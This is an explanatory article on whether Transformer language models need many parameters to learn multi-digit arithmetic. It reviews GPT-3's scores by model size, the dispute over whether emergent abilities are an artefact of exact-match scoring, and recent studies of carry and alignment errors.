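# Does a Transformer need to be large to learn arithmetic? What the evidence says about scale and emergent abilities

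## Arithmetic, scale and emergence: the terms of the question

A Transformer is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The design dates from 2017 and is used in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A Transformer's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers reported that Transformers trained on general text could hardly add multi-digit numbers until they had billions of parameters. Arithmetic became a leading example of an "emergent ability", one that large models have and small ones lack. Researchers have since trained Transformers with a few million parameters to add, and in 2026 they trained some with fewer than a hundred parameters to do so.

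Both findings hold. Whether they conflict depends on the meaning of "emergent" and especially of "need", and settling that requires first explaining how a Transformer does arithmetic.

### How a Transformer reads and writes a sum

A Transformer reads and writes text in units called tokens, and its designers choose how to split numbers into them. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compares three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Mistral and Gemma treat each digit as a token, so "478 + 356 =" becomes eight tokens. Llama 3 mostly groups digits in threes, so it reads 478 as one token and has to produce the whole answer, 834, in one step.

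Inside the network each token position holds a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers updates in turn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe a layer as two additions. Leaving out some rescaling, with h for the vectors at all positions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights that sum to 1 over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a mix of their contents in those proportions. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, applies the same function to every position separately. A Transformer can therefore combine digits from different positions only through attention, and the feed-forward layer then computes on the result.

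After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program running the network picks one, usually the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Given "478 + 356 =", a model that generates one digit at a time outputs 8. With "478 + 356 = 8" as input it outputs 3, and with "478 + 356 = 83" it outputs 4.

Training lowers the per-token loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Training from scratch means starting with random parameters and no earlier training on text. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different results.

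Researchers use coarser scores for finished answers. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. Token edit distance counts the tokens to change, add or remove to correct the answer. A model that writes 824 instead of 834 gets 0 on exact match, the same as a model that writes nonsense, but its edit distance is only 1.

### Adding 478 and 356

To add 478 and 356 on paper, one lines up the digits and starts from the right. First, 8 + 6 = 14, so one writes 4 and carries 1. Next, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Finally, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834.

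Papailiopoulos, who runs a 2026 contest for the smallest Transformer that can add, divides addition into digit alignment, per-digit arithmetic and carry propagation. He assigns alignment to attention, per-digit arithmetic to the feed-forward layers and carry propagation to writing the answer one token at a time. Alignment is not trivial, because the distance between matching digits varies from sum to sum. They are four places apart in the token sequence for 478 + 356 but three apart in the one for 478 + 56.

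How a model works out carries depends on the order in which it writes the answer's digits. Suppose it writes the lowest digit first, as 4, 3, 8. By the time it reaches the tens, the text already shows whether the units produced a carry. They did if the units digit of the answer is smaller than the sum of the two input units digits, as 4 is smaller than 8 + 6. Each new digit then depends on two input digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 possible cases, however long the numbers are. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls this the reversed format and the usual order the plain format.

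In plain format the model must write the hundreds digit before the tens and units. But the hundreds digit can depend on the units. For example, 478 + 321 = 799, while 478 + 326 = 804, so changing only the last digit of the second number changes the first digit of the answer. Lee and colleagues prove a general lemma that an algorithm that writes the highest digit first needs access to every digit of both numbers from the start.

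It does not need them all equally often, though. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) sorts digit pairs into those that always carry, those that never carry, and those that sum to 9, which carry only if the pair to their right does. In 478 + 356, the tens sum to 12, so the leading digit is 8 whatever the units are. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the hundreds and the tens both sum to 9, so the leading 1 depends on the units.

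A carry chain is a run of positions through which one carry passes, as in 9999 + 1. Long chains are rare in random sums. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so in a sum of two random ten-digit numbers, the units digits affect the carry into the highest position about once in a hundred million cases. A model can therefore score very well on random sums without learning to handle long chains. Even models with billions of parameters can fail on short ones. Baeumel and colleagues found that Mistral and Gemma went wrong mainly on three-digit sums whose tens digits add up to 9.

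How much of the carrying happens inside the network also varies. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) examined small two-layer networks that carried internally, without help from digits already written. The first layer mostly added the digits in each position. In the second layer, attention marked the positions that needed a carried 1, and the feed-forward layer added it.

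Multiplication is harder because each column draws on more of the input. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, and give the total for column k as

s(k) = the sum of a(i) × b(j) over all pairs with i + j = k

after which the column works as in addition: add the incoming carry, write the last digit of the result, carry the rest. When both factors have four digits, the fourth digit of the product from the right needs four such products of its own and a carry that depends on six more. The carry, never more than 1 when adding two numbers, can reach 35. Writing the lowest digit first no longer reduces the job to one small table.

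*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that this difficulty comes from writing the problem as a single line of tokens, not from multiplication itself. When the digit products are arranged on a two-dimensional grid, 321 parameters are enough for a network that repeats local steps. But a language model reading ordinary text receives the problem as a single line, so the objection applies more to what multiplication requires than to what will be easy for such a model.

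### What grows when a model scales up

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists three components of scale: training compute, the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens the model processes.

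The components tend to rise together, which makes it hard to attribute an improvement to any one of them. Many families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, use the same number of training examples for every model size. Parameters and compute therefore increase together across the family, and comparing its models reveals little about the effect of data. The components can also change in different directions. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but took similar compute to train because it trained on far more text.

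A score can therefore jump as any of several quantities increases. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, name the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the number of training steps, and there are examples of each in arithmetic.

In *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, Wei and Tay (2022) describe GPT-3's performance on multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, with a substantial jump after that.

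Lee and colleagues kept a network at 10.6 million parameters and varied the number of three-digit sums in its training set. With the sums in reversed format, accuracy went from failing to perfect between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

Gopalani and Hu studied scale in training steps by tracking Transformers with one or two layers as they trained on simple algorithmic tasks, including multi-digit addition. The loss plateaued for many steps and then dropped abruptly. During the plateau, the networks had often already learned an easy part of the answer, such as the final carry in addition. Each step used a fresh batch of examples, so the amount of data grew with the number of steps, whereas Lee and colleagues varied the size of a fixed training set.

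In the last two cases the size of the network never changed, so the curves cannot show that a larger network was necessary. A score can also rise sharply without a sharp change inside the network. Barez and colleagues point to controlled experiments in which many attention components improved gradually and their combined effect produced the jump.

### The 2022 definition of an emergent ability

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. On a graph of performance against scale, the curve stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reduced this to two features, sharpness and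 unpredictability, and questioned both.

"Emergence" has no settled definition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti et al., 2025) surveys around a hundred papers, most of which, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), equate emergence with abilities appearing discontinuously as data or model size grows. In *Emergence* (2025), the physicist Ross McKenzie uses a looser test, novelty, which means that the whole has a property its parts lack. He treats discontinuity and unpredictability as further characteristics that nobody has shown to be necessary or sufficient for novelty. On that view, a large model's arithmetic could count as emergent even if it had improved smoothly throughout. The 2022 definition is more useful for a question about size because it requires a difference between small and large models that researchers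 can look for.

Wei and colleagues explicitly do not claim "that a specific scale is required", a caveat easily lost in later discussion. They write that the scale at which an ability first appears depends on data quality and other factors, and that later work may reach the same ability with a smaller model. For example, on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not.

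In their own list of emergent abilities, addition and subtraction of four- and five-digit numbers emerge at 175 billion parameters. That figure is for GPT-3 under few-shot prompting, in which a trained model gets a few solved examples in its input and no further training. Eight-digit addition with a scratchpad emerges at 40 million parameters in the same list. A scratchpad consists of intermediate steps that the model writes out before its answer (also called a chain of thought), and here the models had extra training on the task. The two figures are not quite comparable, since 40 million is the size at which the scratchpad begins to help. Still, a gap of more than four thousandfold is evidence against the idea that addition requires a particular model size.

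So the definition has to apply within a family of models trained and tested in similar ways. Otherwise, Wei and colleagues would have contradicted themselves, and a single small Transformer that adds would refute every claim that addition is emergent.

### Four things that "size is needed" can mean

A Transformer might need to be large to represent addition at all. This depends on whether suitable parameters exist, which one can show without training by building a hand-coded model, in which a person sets the parameters. A hand-coded adder proves that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find those parameters. Papailiopoulos ranks hand-coded and trained entries separately for this reason.

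A Transformer might need to be large to learn addition from purpose-made data, where the experimenter chooses the format, the mix of easy and hard sums and the number of examples. Lee and colleagues found that larger models helped but were not necessary. In this kind of experiment, failures are harder to interpret than successes. The network that learned reversed addition perfectly stalled at slightly over 85% on plain sums, even with 10,000 examples, so anyone who had tried only the plain format might well have blamed the network's size.

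Learning addition from general text is a different problem from learning it from purpose-made data. GPT-3 was not trained specifically on addition. Sums are scattered through general text, usually written with the highest digit first, and the model must use the same parameters for all the other text too. A threshold in the billions of parameters may therefore reflect how scarce and awkward the examples are, more than how many parameters addition requires. Success with purpose-made data does not settle this, because a network that learns from thousands of tidy examples might fail to learn addition from web text. Failure on general text also does not set a lower limit on the size of a network that can represent addition.

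Finally, a Transformer might need to be large to add numbers longer than any in its training, an ability researchers call length generalisation. A person who understands carrying can practise on five-digit numbers and then add twenty-digit ones. Lee and colleagues trained networks on numbers of every length up to a limit except one, and the networks struggled with the omitted length. They had learned to add numbers of the lengths they trained on, but their accuracy on those sums does not show whether more parameters would have helped them add numbers of other lengths.

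## Arithmetic scores across families of language models

The evidence that addition takes billions of parameters comes from surveys of models trained on general text. A developer trains a family of models that share a design but differ in size. Researchers give every model the same addition problems, with no extra training, and plot the share of correct answers against size. If the small models score near zero and the large ones score well above it, Wei and colleagues call the ability emergent.

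Such a survey measures how much addition a model learned while being trained to predict general text. It provides evidence about whether a Transformer has to be large to learn addition this way, but little evidence about how many parameters a network needs in order to do addition.

### GPT-3's ten arithmetic tests

The best-known of these surveys comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The OpenAI team trained eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and wrote ten arithmetic tests. Eight cover addition and subtraction of two- to five-digit numbers. The other two are two-digit multiplication and expressions with three single-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8). Each test has 2,000 random problems worded as questions ("What is 48 plus 76?"), and only an exact answer counts.

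These are the percentages of correct answers on five of the tests when each question followed 50 solved examples:

| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition | 5-digit addition | 2-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 2.85 |
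| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0 | 6.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 7.05 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.3 | 29.2 |

GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition rises from 2% to 12% as the model grows more than fiftyfold, then jumps to 55.5% when the model doubles in size. On five-digit addition, accuracy is zero until the 13-billion-parameter model, which answers one of 2,000 problems correctly (0.05%). Wei and Tay describe GPT-3's addition as flat up to 13 billion parameters, which fits the longer sums but not the two-digit ones.

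Wei and colleagues list four- and five-digit addition and subtraction as abilities that emerge at 175 billion parameters. At that size, GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums right. Its accuracy on subtraction was similar, at 26.8% and 9.9%. The entry is consistent with their definition of emergence, which only requires a score well above chance, and the chance of guessing a five-digit sum is practically nil. An ability can therefore be listed as emerging at a size where the model still gets most answers wrong.

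The model sizes in the same list depend heavily on what score counts as emergence. The list puts three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 scored 8.4% and 9.2%. If 8% is enough, two-digit addition emerged at 2.7 billion. With a threshold of 80%, two- and three-digit addition emerged only in the 175-billion-parameter model, and four-digit addition did not emerge in any GPT-3 model.

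The tests are also a little easier than their names suggest. For "four-digit" addition, Brown and colleagues drew both numbers at random from 0 to 9,999, so 19% of the problems should contain at least one number with fewer than four digits, as their sample problem, 9923 + 617, does. The same 19% applies at every length. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8.4% on three-digit addition. Since that is below 19% and they report only one score per test, its correct answers could have come mostly from sums like 412 + 57, though there is no evidence that they did.

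To check whether the largest model had memorised its answers, the researchers searched the training text for the three-digit problems in two common phrasings. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search would have missed sums laid out in columns or tables, so the true overlap may be higher, but it would have to be about a hundred times higher to account for a score of 80%. The researchers also noticed that wrong answers often lacked a carried 1, which suggests the model was trying to calculate and making mistakes.

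The scores also depend on how many solved examples the prompt contains. Brown and colleagues write that performance drops somewhat with fewer examples, and the largest model's score on three-digit addition fell from 80.4% with 50 examples to 65.5% with one and 34.2% with none. But the 13-billion-parameter model did better at addition with one example than with 50, scoring 73% against 55.5% on two-digit sums and 15.4% against 8.4% on three-digit sums. So part of the gap between the two largest models in the usual plot seems to reflect how well each uses a long list of examples, and not only how well it adds.

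### Different thresholds for different families and tests

Wei and colleagues plotted a second arithmetic curve, from BIG-Bench. The task combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, and each model saw two solved examples. GPT-3's score rises clearly above zero at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training compute. The score of Google's LaMDA does so at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations, roughly five times as much of each. If arithmetic required a fixed model size, both families' scores would have risen at the same size.

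Arithmetic can also have a late threshold, an early one or none, depending on which of BIG-Bench's several arithmetic tasks is plotted. The task plotted here is "modified arithmetic", according to an appendix. The same appendix lists "simple arithmetic" among tasks where scores rose smoothly with size, and puts the task called just "arithmetic" under "Other", with the remark that it emerged at 1 billion parameters. When Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by the shape of their curves, a relatively low proportion of those labelled arithmetic or mathematics were emergent. They had not expected this, since some of the first examples of emergence came from arithmetic.

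The paper's list of emergent abilities gives 40 million parameters for eight-digit addition with a scratchpad, but this is only the size at which the scratchpad began to help LaMDA. The list doesn't report accuracy, so the model may still have got most of the sums wrong. The 40 million figure is also a little uncertain, because the paper's table of models gives 57 million parameters for the LaMDA model with the same training compute. Either way, a model with tens of millions of parameters got some benefit from practice and written steps on sums longer than any GPT-3 was tested on, which counts against treating 13 billion parameters as a requirement.

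### Why the curves cannot isolate size

All eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so the 175-billion-parameter model used almost 14 times the training compute of the 13-billion-parameter one. Separating the effect of size from that of compute would require training a small model for much longer. Without such a run, a survey of finished models can't show whether the 13-billion-parameter model would have learned three-digit addition from another trillion tokens.

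The LaMDA models also differ in how much text they were trained on. Wei and colleagues list 132 billion training tokens for the 29-billion-parameter model and 292 billion for the next larger one, where the BIG-Bench score jumps. (The larger model has 69 billion parameters in their table and 68 billion in their text.) Parameters, text and compute all at least doubled between the two models, so plotting the score against parameters alone makes the whole jump look like an effect of parameter count.

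The tested sizes are also far apart where accuracy rises most. Most steps in the GPT-3 family multiply the size by two or three, but the last one, from 13 to 175 billion parameters, multiplies it by more than 13. Accuracy on three-digit addition rises from 8.4% to 80.4% over that last step. Models with 30 and 80 billion parameters might have shown whether the rise was steady or sudden, but nobody trained them. The results therefore show only that the ability emerges somewhere above 13 billion parameters and no later than 175 billion.

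Missing model sizes may not explain all of the sharpness, since two-digit addition gained more than 40 points between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, where the size only doubled. Whole-answer scoring may exaggerate that jump, which is why other researchers have re-scored GPT-3's outputs with less strict measures. Each point on the curve also comes from a single training run, so chance could have affected it.

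Tokenisation is a different sort of confound. GPT-3's tokeniser merges common strings of characters, so how it splits a number depends partly on how common the number's digit strings are. All GPT-3 models share this tokeniser, so it can't by itself explain differences between sizes. But it can make addition harder for all of them, so that a model must be larger to reach a given score, and it makes families harder to compare. PaLM splits numbers into single digits. Wei and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat larger models on some BIG-Bench tasks, along with training data that contained more code and more languages. They add that the cost of computing had kept anyone from testing these differences separately.

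Newer evidence shows that tokenisation can change a single model's scores, even though its size is fixed. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models to add numbers of up to 100 digits. The tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so a seven-digit number becomes two three-digit tokens and a leftover single digit. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. However, models that always use single-digit tokens misaligned the two numbers more often overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may help with alignment and that mixing token lengths lowers accuracy.

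### Scores without tools or written steps since 2025

Models much smaller than GPT-3 now do simple addition almost perfectly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four open models that had been through general training only, with no tuning on instructions or on arithmetic:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens for numbers | Addition (%) | Subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | several digits | 99.0 | 99.5 |
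| Llama 3 | 8 billion | several digits | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | single digits | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | several digits | 100 | 100 |

GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter model, the closest in size to OLMo 2, scored 11.9% on two-digit addition and 0.9% on three-digit addition. The sums in the newer test may have been easier, which would weaken the comparison. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) criticizes most recent studies of how language models do arithmetic internally for leaving out problems with carries.

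Dalton's own sums have two, four or six digits and do include carries, in balanced numbers. Dalton tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at three successive stages of the training that follows general pre-training. At each stage, the model answered each problem once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. Among problems where it finished both attempts, writing out the steps made no significant difference at the first two stages and added 6.2 percentage points at the last. The steps apparently matter much less here than the scratchpad results would suggest. But counting only finished attempts may hide some of their effect, since the last-stage model often failed to finish its reasoning on six-digit sums, leaving those problems out of the comparison.

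A small model's errors in multiplication can show partial learning that a score of zero for the whole answer would hide. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small base models on 16,991 multiplication problems of varied length. When small models from Alibaba's Qwen family got one of the lower digits wrong, the wrong digit usually had the correct parity, meaning it was odd or even as it should have been. Wrong higher digits tended to be off by one, as if the model had mishandled a carry. The parity of a product's last digit is easy to get right because the digit is odd only when both factors are odd.

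At the other end of the range, frontier models can add long numbers without writing out steps, but not reliably. Bie and colleagues generated 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits and told the models to write only the answer. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and the open model Gemma 3 27B. At 20 digits most of them made a noticeable number of errors, and accuracy kept falling as the numbers grew. The instruction alone doesn't stop a reasoning model from working in hidden text before it answers, so the scores may somewhat overstate how well the models add without steps.

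Two kinds of mistake account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by a few places. In what Bie and colleagues call a close carry error, the model carries when a column sums to 9 or fails to carry when it sums to 10. For example, it might add 10 and 19 and get 39 instead of 29.

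Close carry errors look largely like independent accidents. If a model slips on each close carry with probability p, and a sum has n of them, the chance of avoiding every slip is

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries. If the slip rate p is 2%, a 20-digit sum, which has around four close carries, comes out free of these errors 92% of the time. A 100-digit sum has around twenty and comes out free of them 67% of the time. The slip rate is the same in both, so a lower score on longer numbers doesn't necessarily mean that the model is unable to add them. Gemma follows the formula closely, while several of the other models were more accurate than it predicts on the last close carry in a sum.

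Bie and colleagues conclude from the persistent errors that scaling alone is unlikely to fix addition, although they found that bigger models generally did better. Their survey is poor evidence about scale because the models come from several companies and differ in training data and tokenisers as well as size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have not published parameter counts for their proprietary models. The survey does show that in 2025 these systems still did not add reliably, even though they were far more capable overall than GPT-3. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Its remaining errors came from not using a program or from miscopying the result.

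Without written steps, models reach their limit at much shorter numbers in multiplication than in addition. Most models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) solved over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but five-digit ones were beyond the frontier models, and the main test used four digits. Six years earlier, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored only 29.2% on two-digit multiplication, so the limit has risen by a digit or two. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports a similar split. Models with little or no reasoning did very well on addition but very poorly on multiplication and division, even when scored on how close their answers were. Models that could reason at length did much better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

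### What moved the threshold

In the GPT-3 family, only the 175-billion-parameter model could add three-digit numbers most of the time. If the simple sums in *Modular Arithmetic* are roughly comparable, the size at which a model learns to add competently from general training has fallen at least twentyfold, to 7 or 8 billion parameters. The minimum may well be lower, since these were the smallest models in that test. There is no such figure for long numbers, because even the largest models still make mistakes with them.

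Size can't have caused this shift, because the newer models succeed at a size where GPT-3 failed. Tokenisation probably helped, but no single scheme can fully explain the shift, because Gemma 2, which splits numbers into single digits, and Llama 3, which groups digits together, both score 98% or more. The four models also didn't need instruction tuning or training specifically on arithmetic after their general training.

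That leaves general training as the most likely cause of the gain. Developers now train models of this size on trillions of tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and give more attention to mathematics and code when choosing the text. Some of the gain could in principle come from test problems appearing in the training data. Dalton checked for this in Olmo 3 and found little exact overlap between the four- and six-digit test sums and the public data from the later training stages, though the check doesn't rule out exposure during pre-training. Training on more text also uses more compute, and the newer models differ from GPT-3 in architecture, so the surveys can't show how much each change contributed.

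## Re-scoring the same answers: metrics and test size

The tests that made arithmetic a leading example of emergence gave GPT-3 credit only for completely correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this scoring creates the apparent jump in ability. In their view, larger models get steadily better at predicting each digit, but exact match hides most of the improvement until the models get nearly every digit right. Researchers can test this by re-scoring the outputs of existing models.

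### How steady progress can look like a jump

The argument starts from the per-token loss, which in many neural networks falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues write it as a power law:

loss(N) = (N / c)ᵅ

Here c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so larger models have a lower loss. The power law is only an illustration, and another smooth decline would serve as well. By the definition of the loss, the probability p that the model gives to the correct token is

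p = exp(−loss)

Now suppose that an answer has L tokens, and that the model has the same chance p of getting each one right, independently of the others. Then

exact match ≈ pᴸ

expected token errors ≈ L(1 − p)

The number of token errors is roughly the token edit distance. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, the formulas give:

| Loss per token | Chance p of a correct digit | Exact match | Expected errors |
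|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one error per answer on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But exact-match accuracy rises by 14 percentage points in the first case and 42 in the second. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might conclude that the model had suddenly learned to add.

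Exact-match scoring mainly delays the rise in accuracy as models grow. Requiring L correct tokens multiplies the loss in the exponent by L, and under a power law that has the same effect as shrinking the model by a fixed factor. With model size on a logarithmic axis, the curve for five tokens therefore has the same shape as the curve for one token but lies further to the right. If every tenfold increase in size halves the loss, the shift is about two hundredfold, and exact-match accuracy can never rise by more than 25 percentage points from a tenfold increase. For a very steep jump, the loss on the task has to fall steeply as well.

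### When a score of zero hides progress

Exact match also needs a large test to register weak performance. A model with p = 0.3 gets a whole five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). On a 100-item test it has about a 78% chance of recording no correct answer at all:

(1 − 0.0024)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

It would then look no better than a model that guesses digits at random and gets each one right with probability 0.1. Counting wrong digits would easily separate the two, since the first model averages 3.5 errors per answer and the random guesser averages 4.5.

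Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution as the smallest difference it can register, which they put at one divided by the number of test items. If the resolution is too coarse, a slowly rising curve can look flat. They argue that this, together with a shortage of models at the large end of the range, makes the eventual rise look more abrupt than it is.

The original GPT-3 tests had 2,000 problems each, so they were much less prone to this than a 100-item test. A model with p = 0.3 would almost certainly have got at least one five-digit answer right. Still, a score of zero out of 2,000 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 0.15%, or a p of 0.27. The models could therefore have improved from random guessing to getting about a quarter of the digits right while still scoring zero on five-digit addition.

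### Re-scoring GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to outside users in March 2023 (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). They showed each model two solved examples, then asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones.

Exact-match scores on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger, but the same outputs improved smoothly with model size when the researchers scored them by token edit distance. When they generated more test problems, every model, including the smallest, did better than chance on exact match. Longer answers affected the two scores roughly as the formulas predict. Each extra digit reduced exact match by a similar factor, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

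The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes that the new curves are smooth. It points to irregularities at several answer lengths and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues claim a "qualitative" match with their formula, without error bounds or a statistical test. It also objects to the logarithmic vertical axis in the plot for the larger test, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look like another modest step.

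A logarithmic axis is reasonable for checking whether small models score above zero, but it can't show that the jump has gone. A bigger weakness is that there are only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the two largest, so the edit-distance curve could bend sharply within that gap and still look smooth.

### Metrics across BIG-Bench and in vision models

If the metric creates the jumps, they should appear under some metrics and be absent under others. To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at published results from BIG-Bench, using a score that the benchmark's creators had designed to find sudden improvements:

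emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / median change between neighbouring model sizes

The score is negative if the highest result comes from a smaller model than the lowest result does. BIG-Bench tasks use 39 preferred metrics, and at most five of them showed possible emergence.

Whether an ability counts as emergent depends on the cut-off. The survey sets it at 100 and calls this very strict, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition give a value of about 320, so that ability counts as emergent. Its two-digit scores fall short at about 33, even though they include two successive gains of more than 40 points.

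Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper on emergence, had compiled by hand. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases on BIG-Bench. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. This fits the explanation, but both metrics are common, so they would account for many of the cases even if the choice of metric made no difference. The 92% would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two metrics.

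Changing the metric for the same model and task is a more direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for Google's LaMDA models, replacing multiple-choice grade with the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer), and the jumps disappeared. According to the survey, however, this comparison covered only three tasks, one of which had not shown a jump under the original metric.

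The researchers also set out to create jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen threshold, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. In other experiments, networks classified handwritten characters or digits, and the larger ones again appeared to make a leap when networks got credit only for classifying a whole group correctly.

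These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but they are weaker evidence that metrics created the jumps in arithmetic. One reason is that an image classifier's mistakes on separate digits can be close to independent, whereas the digits of a sum depend on one another.

Schaeffer and colleagues are not entirely consistent in how strongly they state their conclusion. In discussing earlier work, they write that "metric choice is likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In their conclusion, they say only that the previously reported cases might be a mirage and that language models could still have emergent abilities. The evidence better supports this weaker claim.

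### Digit errors are not independent

The formula pᴸ treats all digits as equally hard and their errors as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the errors are not independent, but defend the formula as an approximation that produces curves of the right general shape. Independence fails when adding numbers because carries link the digits.

Probabilities can be multiplied even when digits depend on each other. If a model draws each digit at random according to its predictions, its chance of producing the correct answer is exactly the product of its chances of getting each digit right, given the correct digits before it. The per-token loss measures those same chances. Using a single p for every digit of every sum is a problem because some digits and sums are much harder than others.

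The formula's prediction can be far from the actual exact match. Suppose a model makes half an error per five-digit answer on average, so p is 0.9 and the formula predicts an exact match of 59%. If the model gets every digit wrong in one sum out of ten and makes no mistakes in the rest, its exact match is 90%. If it gets a single digit wrong in half the sums, its exact match is 50%. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, so that average alone doesn't determine how many sums the model gets right.

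Recent models make both kinds of mistake. Bie and colleagues measured the edit distance of wrong answers to sums of 40 to 80 digits and found that most models' errors fell into two groups. Carrying mistakes typically changed only a few digits, while misaligning the two numbers made much of the answer wrong.

Carry errors are also concentrated in certain sums, as Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found with Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. They gave it 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, they calculated what they call the carry potential:

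Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the input digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The whole-number part of Φ is the carry. If the next two columns sum to 14 and 11, for example, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds it down to get the carry. A small error in the estimate is harmless when Φ is 1.51 but can change the carry when Φ is 0.99 or 1.01. The model's mistakes fit this account, since they cluster where Φ is close to a whole number and the wrong digit is usually off by one.

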